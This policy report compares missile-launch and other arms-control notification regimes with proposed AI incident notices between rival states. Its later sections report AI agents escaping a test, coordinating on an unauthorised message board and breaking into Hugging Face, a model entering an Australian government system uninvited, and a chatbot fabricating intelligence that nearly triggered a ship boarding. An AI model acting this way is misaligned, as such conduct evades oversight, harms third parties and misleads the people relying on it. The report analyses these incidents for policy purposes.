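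Li Chijiang, China's disarmament ambassador, replied that China does not subscribe to the code and so is not bound by it. Li called the notice a voluntary gesture of goodwill and added that China had conducted only three ICBM tests, the fewest of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026)). Li must have been counting only flights into the open ocean, because China has tested long-range missiles over its own territory for decades. In this account, Li did not dispute the American figure of two hours.

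Two hours' notice is short by the standard of the 1988 agreement, but it may have given China most of the protection it needed. A notice protects its sender as soon as the officers watching the radar know about the launch. Russia's 2024 Oreshnik notice, which the Kremlin says came half an hour before the launch, was probably early enough for that.

By contrast, the sender loses more with every extra hour of notice. Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told Reuters, in a report MarineLink carried, that the United States and others would study the test closely for insights into Chinese capability. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers about 74 kilometres in two hours and 890 in a day, so a day's notice lets ships reach the impact area from a stretch of sea 144 times as large as two hours' notice does. More warning also leaves more time for objections. When China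 notified Japan of the test, Japan urged it to reconsider.

Chinese state media made the complaint about secrecy openly in the editorial *Whom do 41 countries think they are scaring?* (Global Times, 2026), which cites unnamed analysts who think Washington wants longer notice to probe China's nuclear secrets. The editorial also argues that the American-Russian notices serve those two countries' own strategic stability and set no standard for anyone else. That argument is fair as far as the 1988 agreement goes. The suspicion about secrets is self-serving but not absurd, particularly for a submarine, whose position China would want to hide until the last moment. The 1988 agreement deals with that problem by letting the sender name only a broad area of ocean.

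Other explanations also fit. Taiwan's presidential office called the test an attempt at intimidation, and a state that wants to unsettle its neighbours gains less from reassuring them. The launch also coincided with Australia and Fiji signing a defence pact. And China has accepted regular notices with a partner it trusts more. It signed a launch notification agreement with Russia in 2009 but has resisted one with the United States on grounds of operational security and intelligence gathering, according to Alberque and colleagues.

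The Chinese case supports a narrower claim than "notices survive if they are easy to give". China notified Washington before this test, as it had before an ICBM test over the Pacific in 2024, though no agreement required it to. But it gave the short, vague kind of notice that is easiest to give, and it has refused to make notification a regular practice that others could hold it to.

Before the July test, the United States, Britain and France had proposed a more regular arrangement. Their joint statement of May 2026 called for multilateral talks on measures such as "establishing a ballistic missile and space launch notification mechanism", as quoted by Kimball (2026) in *The CTBT at 30*. The passage gives no deadline or format. The declaration from the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention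 launch notices.

### Missed notices and unbroken lists in South Asia

India and Pakistan signed an agreement on missile tests in October 2005. Each must notify the other of a test at least 72 hours before the start of a five-day launch window. Test flights must stay at least 40 kilometres from the border, and impacts at least 75 kilometres. The agreement renews automatically unless one side gives notice that it is leaving.

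On paper, this agreement is at least as strict as the American-Russian arrangement. But in interviews that Alberque and colleagues held in New Delhi and Islamabad between 2022 and 2025, senior officials on each side complained that the other had failed to announce tests. Some of the complaints may concern launches that the agreement doesn't cover. The officials mentioned submarine-launched missiles, which are exempt unless the submarine is on the surface or the test is on land. Cruise missiles are exempt altogether.

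Even so, these notices between two nuclear rivals take little effort to send, and they seem to be less reliable than the 1988 ones. One reason may be that they pass between foreign ministries and embassies, with no equivalent of the risk reduction centres. The sender may also benefit less, because neither country is known to have anything like the American or Russian early warning system, or a policy of firing on warning.

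An accident in 2022 is harder to reconcile with the explanation. On 9 March India launched a BrahMos cruise missile by mistake, and it crashed after flying more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace. India could not have given advance notice of an accident, but it could have used its hotlines immediately. It used none of them and acknowledged the launch at a press conference 48 hours later. Some Pakistani leaders still suspect the launch was deliberate.

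A quick call would have revealed no military secret and might have prevented a retaliatory strike, but it would have meant admitting a serious blunder to a rival. Disclosure can also damage officials' standing at home, and here embarrassment may have been enough to keep them silent.

India and Pakistan have been much more dependable with another disclosure. Under a 1988 agreement, they promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every 1 January they exchange lists of those installations with their coordinates. The exchanges began in 1992 and have continued through repeated crises. In May 2025 the two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft, and they exchanged lists again on 1 January 2026.

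A list of nuclear sites reveals fairly little, though it sounds more sensitive than the date of a missile test. Reactors and fuel plants are large, fixed and mostly known already, each government decides what to declare, and nobody inspects. The sender also gets a definite benefit, because the other side has promised not to attack the places covered by the agreement. Both governments announce the exchange, which falls on a fixed date, so a missed year would be widely reported, whereas a missed test notice usually leads to a private complaint.

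India made a distinction similar to Russia's during the same crisis. In April 2025 it suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers it shares with Pakistan, and stopped sending routine river data. That August it still warned Pakistan of floods, but through its diplomats in Islamabad instead of the treaty's commission. India presumably benefited little from the warning, so it may have given it simply because withholding it would have drowned people and gained India nothing.

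### The joint warning centre that never opened

After the alarm over the Norwegian rocket in 1995, Washington and Moscow tried to build a more ambitious system than the 1988 notices. In June 2000 they signed a memorandum to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work together, with 62 Russian support staff. Each country would report launches detected by its own early warning system. The first phase would cover American and Russian ICBMs and SLBMs, and later phases would add shorter-range missiles and some launches by other countries.

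Under a second memorandum, signed that December, each side would announce its space launches and any ballistic missile launch that would travel more than 500 kilometres and climb higher than 500 kilometres. Each side would give notice between 24 hours and 30 days before a four-day launch window, then send a further message within 48 hours after the launch, which the 1988 agreement does not require.

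Neither scheme operated. Alberque and colleagues blame the new Bush administration's preference for missile defence and disputes over money, taxes and liability. Russia refused to carry out the notification memorandum while American missile defence plans with NATO went ahead. Talks continued under President Barack Obama, but the two governments abandoned them after Russia violated the INF Treaty. Earlier, in April 2008, President George W. Bush told Putin he worried that a test launch could be misunderstood and lead to nuclear war. Both hoped to reach an understanding on the subject, but there is no sign that they did.

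The centre's failure is easier to explain. It needed a building, a budget and years of joint work, and it would have shown each side something about how well the other's satellites could detect launches. Russia's coverage had gaps at the time, which its generals presumably did not want to reveal.

The notification memorandum fits the pattern less well, because it mostly extended a message the two countries already sent. But that overlap also meant they could do without it. The 1988 agreement already covered the most dangerous launches, so Russia could refuse the extra notices to protest about missile defence at little risk to itself. The Soviet Union had similarly held back launch notices in the early 1980s to get a wider treaty. A low risk from disclosure seems to help an existing notice survive much more than it helps a new one get started.

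A third scheme did start, but NATO and Russia abandoned it in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. They had linked civil and military radar stations from Norway to Turkey so that coordination centres in Warsaw and Moscow could share a picture of the air traffic between them. The system began working in 2011, and the two sides practised using it to track a hijacked airliner. Sharing the picture revealed little that mattered militarily, but it took a lot of joint upkeep, and a hijacked airliner was less frightening than a misread nuclear missile launch.

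### Conventional forces and test-ban data

Russia's exchanges on conventional forces ended much as the explanation would predict. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, capped tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Every year its members gave each other detailed accounts of their forces and where they were based, which inspectors could check at short notice. Russia suspended the treaty in December 2007 and formally left in November 2023. By then it had also stopped taking part in the Vienna Document's yearly data exchange.

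By the time of the full-scale war, these exchanges had an obvious drawback for Russia. Ukraine takes part in the Vienna Document, so Russia would have been sending information about its army directly to the country it was invading.

The 2007 suspension fits the pattern less neatly, because there was no such war. Russia objected to restrictions on moving forces within its own territory, and to NATO members' refusal to ratify an updated treaty until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova. Russia stopped sharing data as a by-product of this dispute over limits. Similarly, in 2023, harmless parts of New START ended along with the inspections. This suggests that whether a disclosure continues can depend as much on the treaty it belongs to as on what it reveals.

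Test-ban monitoring is different because most of the world shares the data. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions but has not entered into force, because nine states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Its monitoring network already operates provisionally, with stations that detect underground shocks and sample the air for radioactive particles. Russia hosts about 30 of the network's facilities.

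In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to match the United States, which has signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russian officials said their monitoring stations would keep working. Kimball said in October 2026 that the monitoring network was operating and was more effective than the treaty's negotiators had envisioned. Given his statement, it is unlikely that Russia has withdrawn from the network completely. But the network can work well without data from a few stations, so his statement doesn't show that all the Russian stations are reporting.

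Russian monitoring stations have not always kept sending data. In August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range in northern Russia killed several nuclear specialists, and within days a number of the stations stopped transmitting. Their air samples might have helped foreign scientists work out what had exploded. Russian officials said that sending the data was voluntary, and some stations later resumed.

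That gap came when Russia had ratified the treaty and had no new break in relations with any country. Russia normally gives up almost nothing by sharing its data, and it gets access to everyone else's. The flow was interrupted on the few days when the data might have revealed a secret. Officials blamed technical faults at some stations. That is possible, but the timing makes it hard to believe that faults explain every outage.

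### Why did Russia keep to New START's limits?

Russia's voluntary observance of New START's limits looks like the clearest exception to the pattern, because a government gives up more by forgoing weapons it could deploy than by announcing a test flight.

It is uncertain how much the warhead limit constrained Russia. Russia was already almost at the limit, so keeping to it ruled out any real increase, though Russia may have gone slightly over in 2024, as the State Department suspected. Russia was also fighting an expensive conventional war in which additional strategic warheads were of little use, so it may have had no strong wish to deploy more before 2026.

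The limits also worked by reciprocity. The United States was well below the warhead ceiling, and its missiles and submarines could carry more warheads than they did, so an open Russian breach would have given it a reason to build up. In the model's terms, Russia gave something up by restraining itself, but this was worthwhile as long as the United States did the same. Inspections worked the same way before the war, but they became more dangerous to Russia when it began, and the limits did not.

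The case therefore counts against any claim that only commitments that demand little survive a breakdown in relations. It is compatible with the claim that commitments requiring disclosure are less likely to survive, since Russia could stay within the limits without showing anyone anything. Russia was more willing to limit its weapons than to let Americans count them, even though the counts would have made its restraint believable.

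### Does it matter who receives the notice?

The notification arrangements that have lasted best are between two states that can detect each other's launches within minutes and keep missiles ready to fire. This may be because a misunderstanding puts the sender in real danger only when the receiver has both early warning and missiles on alert, so a notice protects the sender most in that case. A receiver that can't see a launch can't mistake it for an attack while the missile is in flight, and one that can see it but has nothing ready to fire has time to find out what happened.

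This is an inference from a few cases, and no government has given it as its reason, but it fits several of them. Russia could drop its Hague Code notices because the United States, the only recipient with large forces ready to fire on warning, was already getting the same information through another channel. India and Pakistan may be careless with test notices partly because neither could act on a warning within minutes. China agreed to exchange regular notices with Russia, which has warning satellites and missiles on alert.

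The American response to China's tests fits the pattern less well. The United States also has both, so China should have had good reason to notify it properly, but the July notice came late and gave little detail. Two hours was still enough to tell the radar officers what they were seeing, so the case is consistent with the inference. But an explanation that fits both 24 hours' notice and two hours' notice is hard to disprove.

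One can also argue the opposite about South Asia. Missiles fly between India and Pakistan in a few minutes, and officers with poor sensors may be more likely to assume the worst. If so, the two governments need notices more than Washington and Moscow do, and the gaps in Indian and Pakistani notices suggest that governments neglect even messages that protect them.

China may provide a better test of the pattern. If it builds up its early warning system and keeps more missiles ready to fire, the United States would have more to gain from telling Beijing about American missile tests, even if Beijing promised nothing in return.

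### The cases side by side

The scores below are judgements, and "sender's benefit" means what the sender gains beyond any notice it already sends.

| Arrangement | Disclosure cost | Sender's benefit | Reciprocity | Separate legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Russian launch notices (1988) | Low | High | Yes | Yes | Probably unbroken |
| Russia's Hague Code notices | Low | Low | None from the United States until 2010 | Political promise only | Halted in 2008; Russia says it now takes part |
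| Rules for aircraft over Syria | Low | High | Yes | Own memorandum | Suspended in 2017, soon resumed |
| China's notice of July 2026 | Low for hours, higher for a day | High | No standing exchange with Washington | None | Sent, but late and thin |
| India-Pakistan test notices | Low | Moderate | Yes | Yes | Continue, with gaps |
| India-Pakistan facility lists | Low | Moderate | Yes | Yes | Every year since 1992 |
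| Joint Data Exchange Center | Moderate | Moderate | Planned | Own memorandum, incomplete | Never opened |
| Launch notification memorandum (2000) | Low | Low | Planned | Own memorandum | Never started |
| NATO-Russia air picture | Low | Low | Yes | Own programme | Abandoned in 2014 |
| Russia's test-ban monitoring data | Usually low | Low | Yes, among many states | Treaty not in force | Probably continues; interrupted in 2019 |
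| Data and inspections on conventional forces in Europe | High in wartime | Low | Yes, at first | Own treaty | Russia suspended in 2007, left in 2023 |
| New START's limits | None, but costly in weapons | Low | Yes | No | Apparently kept, or nearly, until 2026 |

A separate legal basis does not seem to determine whether states keep to an arrangement. India and Pakistan have an agreement devoted to test notices and still miss some, while Russia roughly kept to limits that it said no longer bound it. A separate agreement probably helped the 1988 notices by keeping them out of the dispute over New START, but it can't be enough on its own.

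A light burden isn't enough to keep an arrangement going either. Most of the arrangements in the table impose little burden, but some of these lapsed, faltered or never began. A heavy burden is a better predictor of how an arrangement will fare, since the data exchanges and inspections on conventional forces ended, as New START's inspections did.

These cases don't show whether states keep sending notices because they benefit from sending them or because their rivals send them too. The 1988 notices have both features. They also take little effort, rest on a binding agreement and go through a permanently staffed channel, so any of these could be the main reason they have continued. There is little evidence from cases without reciprocity. Russia stopped its Hague Code notices, but those were largely redundant. The Oreshnik notice and China's notices of 2024 and 2026 went out without a standing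 exchange, but they were single messages about unusual launches. No state in these cases has kept up routine notices for many years while its main rival sent none in return.

These dozen cases are not independent, since Russia appears in most of them and several belong to the same long dispute over missile defence. It is also easy to score a benefit as low once one knows that the notice stopped. Someone filling in the benefit column for the Hague Code in 2003, before Russia sent its first notice under it, might well have written "moderate".

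## What AI notifications between states exist or have been proposed?

As of early December 2026, no two rival governments appear to exchange regular notices about AI. The United States and China came closest in September, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have published almost nothing about how it will work. The existing detailed rules are domestic and bind companies. They still matter for diplomacy because, while the armed forces that test a missile know when it will fly, private companies build most advanced AI models, and a government may hear of an incident only if the developer reports it.

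### What developers must report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run power grids, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they happened, normally within 15 days. Those authorities will then have to notify the European Commission immediately. AI incident reports will therefore pass routinely between governments, though only within the EU. This has not begun, because the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

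Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. It doesn't define undue delay, but a code of practice published in July 2025 sets deadlines in days. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

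California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The table compares its deadlines with those in the EU code.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days | Same |
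| EU code | A death | 10 days | Same |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Same |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

(A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model.)

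The EU deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be well after the harm. The first report can be short. The company then updates it at least every four weeks and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is death or injury caused by an outsider gaining access to a model's weights, and the second is death or injury caused by the developer losing control of a model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which does not require anyone to be harmed, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

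The California office may forward these reports to the federal government, but the law doesn't require it to. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the office will publish only an anonymised annual summary. If a report did reach the federal government, officials there would have to decide for themselves whether to tell anyone abroad.

Other governments rely on cybersecurity law. Since November 2025, China has required most network operators to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within four hours, whether or not AI was involved. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would similarly require essential services, such as hospitals and power companies, to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Governments can learn from these reports that someone has been attacked,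 but the reports are less help to the government of the country where the attacking model was running, which would have to send the notice.

All of these are reports after the event. The nearest domestic equivalent of a launch notice is Article 52 of the EU's AI Act. It requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was broader. It required US companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

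### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement gave the two governments a way to report an incident to each other.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, met in New York on 20 September 2026 and discussed a proposed notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Bessent spoke of an emergency hotline and named out-of-control agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) among the main risks, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). The officials also discussed early warnings of potential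 threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Early warnings would go further than incident notices, because a government would have to warn the other before any harm occurred.

The published agreement contains much less. Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. The two countries would hold an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and would "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese and White House texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" throughout where China uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi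 agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the term "Super Intelligence".

Neither text defines an incident, and both omit the qualification about national security, which would have excluded minor cases. On 10 November Bessent added that either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. On that reading, the sender reports on itself, as it does under the 1988 agreement, by disclosing that a model from its country has caused or taken part in something serious. Bessent also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release, and presented the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China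 AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

A week later EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would count as reportable or what either side should do after an alert. The 1988 agreement settles most of these questions for missile launches, and there is no need to argue about whether a launch has taken place.

A threshold for AI notifications will be harder to draft. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese writer Wang Zhiyuan, says the main unsettled point is who decides whether a threat to national security is serious. According to Wang, Beijing insists on reciprocity and doesn't want Washington to define the term alone. Wang also cites a count by CLTR, a British research organisation, of 306 cases of AI escaping control in July 2026, or about ten a day worldwide. If states had to report every such case, the few important ones would be hard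 to pick out. A threshold high enough to avoid this would leave much to the judgement of the government reporting the incident, which may find it embarrassing.

Wang links the agreement to a near miss that CNN reported on 18 September. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN cited four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

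Wang infers a connection from the dates, since the New York talks came two days after the story. Neither government has confirmed one, and the talks were preparing for a state visit that must have been planned well before. The case is more useful for showing the limits of an incident channel. The Americans could not have sent a notice about the chatbot's error before the senior analyst found it, and by then the danger had passed. If the boarding had gone ahead, a notice could have explained it afterwards, but asking Beijing about the cargo over an ordinary crisis line might have prevented the boarding. The two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and that may matter more for cases like this one.

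China has so far been willing but cautious. On 28 September, a reporter suggested to Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun that the channel looked closer to the American preference for narrow alerts than to China's broader plans for AI governance. Guo replied that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue, but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, the Russian news agency Sputnik reported. Trump agreed to the alerts but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

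When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to draw up an action plan for China-U.S. relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two governments have so far agreed only to have a channel, and officials could write its missing rules into that plan.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a wider "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain would try to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The G20's membership suits this purpose because it includes the United States, China and Russia.

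The compact has four parts. People should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in; governments and the public should hear about the risks; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage them; and bad actors should not get access to AI. Under the second part, developers should be open about what they know and "quick to report incidents".

Britain's proposal would have companies disclose incidents and known risks to governments and the public, but it doesn't ask governments to notify each other. A public report reaches every government at once, which might make a separate notice unnecessary, but companies and their governments will be least willing to publish incidents that bear on national security. The proposal sets no deadline or threshold for reporting. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, is to publish more detailed standards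 before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Britain plans to seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, so for now it is asking other countries for reporting that it doesn't require at home.

Burnham's announcement also mentioned a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits. The investigation was not finished, but Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. A government in that position would want to know whether the attack came from criminals, a hostile state or a developer's test that got out of control. If it was a test, the developer's government could say so, but the compact would not oblige it to.

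### What researchers have proposed

The first academic proposals concerned military systems. *AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) adapted the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which are modest steps, such as notices and visits, that make rivals less likely to misread each other. It suggested an agreement on autonomous ships and aircraft modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. It also suggested that states could mark these vehicles or declare areas where they would not operate. Each measure would disclose how a state's machines behave or where they go, which an opponent nearby could partly check by watching. The paper appeared nearly two years before ChatGPT and did not focus mainly on commercial models that break into computers.

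Shoker and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, moved the discussion to general-purpose models. The paper reports a workshop that OpenAI held with a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. Participants settled on six measures, and they differ a lot in what they would reveal:

- A crisis hotline commits nobody to disclose anything in particular.
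- Incident sharing passes on accounts of what went wrong.
- Model and system cards describe what a model can do, how its developer tested it and where it fails.
- Watermarks and similar labels show that a piece of content came from an AI.
- Joint testing and exercises let outsiders look for a model's weaknesses.
- Shared datasets and evaluations show how a developer measures danger.

Because most developers are private, the paper concluded that many of these measures would have to involve companies as well as governments.

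In September 2024, scientists including the Canadian machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, signed a statement in Venice calling for agreements on emergency preparedness. National AI safety authorities would register models and make disclosures about them, report incidents, and set in advance the warning signs that would trigger action. The statement shows that some prominent Chinese and Western scientists could agree on these measures. It didn't specify how much detail a registration or report should contain, which is where governments would probably start to disagree.

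*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) assesses research areas by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It rates two areas as most suitable, shared protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI systems. A standard form for incident notices seems to be an example of a shared protocol, since two governments could write one without showing each other a model. But the paper is about joint research, so its findings don't show whether rivals would use a form they had safely designed together.

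EconoTimes summarises two recent commentaries on the American-Chinese channel. Christopher LaRoche, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to send a notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, and warned that distrust could delay even this.

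Notices of training runs are the closest analogy to launch notices, and they have the least official support. The most demanding version is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and an international body would monitor those above 10²². States would have to declare planned runs in advance and disclose the locations of their AI chips so that the body could check compliance. The draft goes much further than notification because it uses these declarations to enforce a limit. It would also prohibit the models that the leading companies now sell.

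A government could instead give only the planned start date and rough size of a training run, without accepting any limit. But it isn't obvious what the recipient would do with this information. Unlike a missile launch, a training run doesn't set off an alarm that a notification would help explain, and from outside it looks like any other work in a data centre.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have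 been trying to find out how the test was scored. Neither a government nor anyone at OpenAI had ordered the attack.

Officials acted publicly some time later. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, since Anthropic had also disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Officials may have heard privately much earlier than these dates.

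The reporting rules may not have required anyone to tell them. The EU code calls for a serious cybersecurity breach to be reported within five days. But the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reports that some lawyers think this exemption covers the episode. The Commission also could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August, after the break-in.

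SB 53 fits the incident no better. The break-in is not known to have injured anyone, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. Agents that hide their communication from their developer may well fall under the fourth category, deception of the developer, but the developer first judges whether this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. A company could read both laws in good faith and conclude that it had nothing to report.

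In this case, Washington had little need for a way to tell another government that the incident was not a deliberate attack, because attacker and victim were both American. An incident the month before came closer to requiring one, because it involved a foreign government. OpenAI said that during internal training and evaluation in June, one of its models entered, uninvited, non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is a close ally of the United States and was unlikely to suspect an American attack.

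If the victim had been a Chinese company that hosts models, and its engineers had seen hundreds of coordinated intruders arriving from American servers, Washington and Beijing could not have used the channel agreed in September, which did not yet exist in July. They had agreed on a hotline for cybercrime in 2015, but the dialogue it belonged to faded after 2017. They could still have used their embassies or the directory of official contacts for cyber incidents that the United Nations has kept since 2024. The United States had a better option with Russia, because the two governments agreed in 2013 to use their risk reduction centres for urgent messages about cyber incidents. None of these channels came with a form for AI incidents or a duty to use it, and the American government would first have had to learn of the incident from OpenAI.

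A useful notice could have been short, giving the time the intrusion began, its source addresses, the fact that the agents had escaped from a company's test, and when the company had shut them down or expected to. The Chinese side could not have confirmed the explanation quickly, because a state that had meant to attack would offer the same one and METR's independent account took weeks. But Chinese engineers could have checked the addresses against their own records at once, and seen within hours whether the intrusion stopped at the stated time.

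## Which AI notifications could survive a rupture?

Launch notices have probably outlasted New START because they protect the sender and reveal little. An AI notice with the same qualities should also have a fair chance of surviving a rupture. The tests and verdicts below are this report's inferences from the missile cases, and no government or study has endorsed them.

### Seven tests for an AI notice

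- The sender gains from not being misread. This is the likeliest reason why Russia announced its Oreshnik strike in 2024.
- The event would soon be visible anyway, as a missile launch is, so the notice gives away little and a missing one is easy to spot.
- The trigger is clear. Nobody has to argue about whether a missile has left the ground.
- The fields are few. The 1988 agreement asks for a date and two areas.
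- The notice admits no fault. India said nothing for 48 hours after it fired a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake.
- The notice has its own legal basis, so a dispute over another treaty doesn't end it.
- A staffed channel already carries routine traffic. India and Pakistan send their test notices through embassies, and each complains that some never came.

These tests matter for different reasons. A government can easily drop a notice that gains it little, as Russia showed with the Hague Code, and after a rupture it will rarely keep sending one that gives away secrets. If the trigger is unclear or the message is embarrassing, the agreement may formally survive while officials fail to send the notice when it matters. The legal basis and the channel help least in choosing a notice, because two governments could create them for any of the eight candidates below.

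| Notice of | Sender gains | Soon visible | Clear trigger | Few fields | Admits no fault | Legal basis and channel | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military exercise with autonomous systems | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partial | Would probably survive |
| Large agent or cyber test | Somewhat | Only if it escapes | If based on a count | Yes | Yes | US-Russian centres could carry it | Could survive if kept narrow |
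| Agent out of control across a border | Yes | Yes, to the victim | Not yet | Yes | No | US-Chinese channel planned | Some would be sent, some not |
| Frontier model release | Hardly | Yes | Fairly | Yes | Yes | None | Easy to drop, with little loss |
| Large training run | Hardly | Partly | Disputed | Yes | Yes | None | Would probably lapse |
| Dangerous-capability result | No | No | No | No | Mostly | None | Would end, or never begin |
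| Stolen model weights | Sometimes | Not at once | Fairly | Yes | No | None | Case by case at best |
| New cryptographic weakness | No | Not until someone uses it | Fairly | Yes, but revealing | Yes | None | Public warning only |

### Exercises, agent tests and escaped agents

A military exercise with autonomous ships, aircraft or vehicles is the closest match to a missile test. The armed forces plan it themselves and know when it will start. The rival will see the machines move and could easily mistake a swarm of drones near its border for the start of an attack. American and Chinese officers may also get a suitable channel, since their governments agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) describes the Chinese statement announcing the agreement as one page long and light on details.

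The word "autonomous" is the weak point, because an observer can count drones but can't see whether a person or a program is choosing their targets. That distinction may also become harder to draw. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites partnerships between defence contractors and leading AI companies, and predicts that militaries will add frontier models to their existing tools. An exercise notice would do better to give the date, the area and the number of uncrewed vehicles, and to leave out how they make decisions. Such a notice would hardly be about AI, which is much of the reason to expect it to last.

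Advance notice of large agent tests would protect the sender if a test went wrong. The benefit is smaller than with a missile, because a network intrusion gives a president more than ten minutes to decide whether to fire. But if hundreds of agents entered a rival's power grid or naval network during a crisis, commanders there might not wait for a careful investigation. Giving notice also doesn't require the government to admit fault, because nothing has gone wrong yet.

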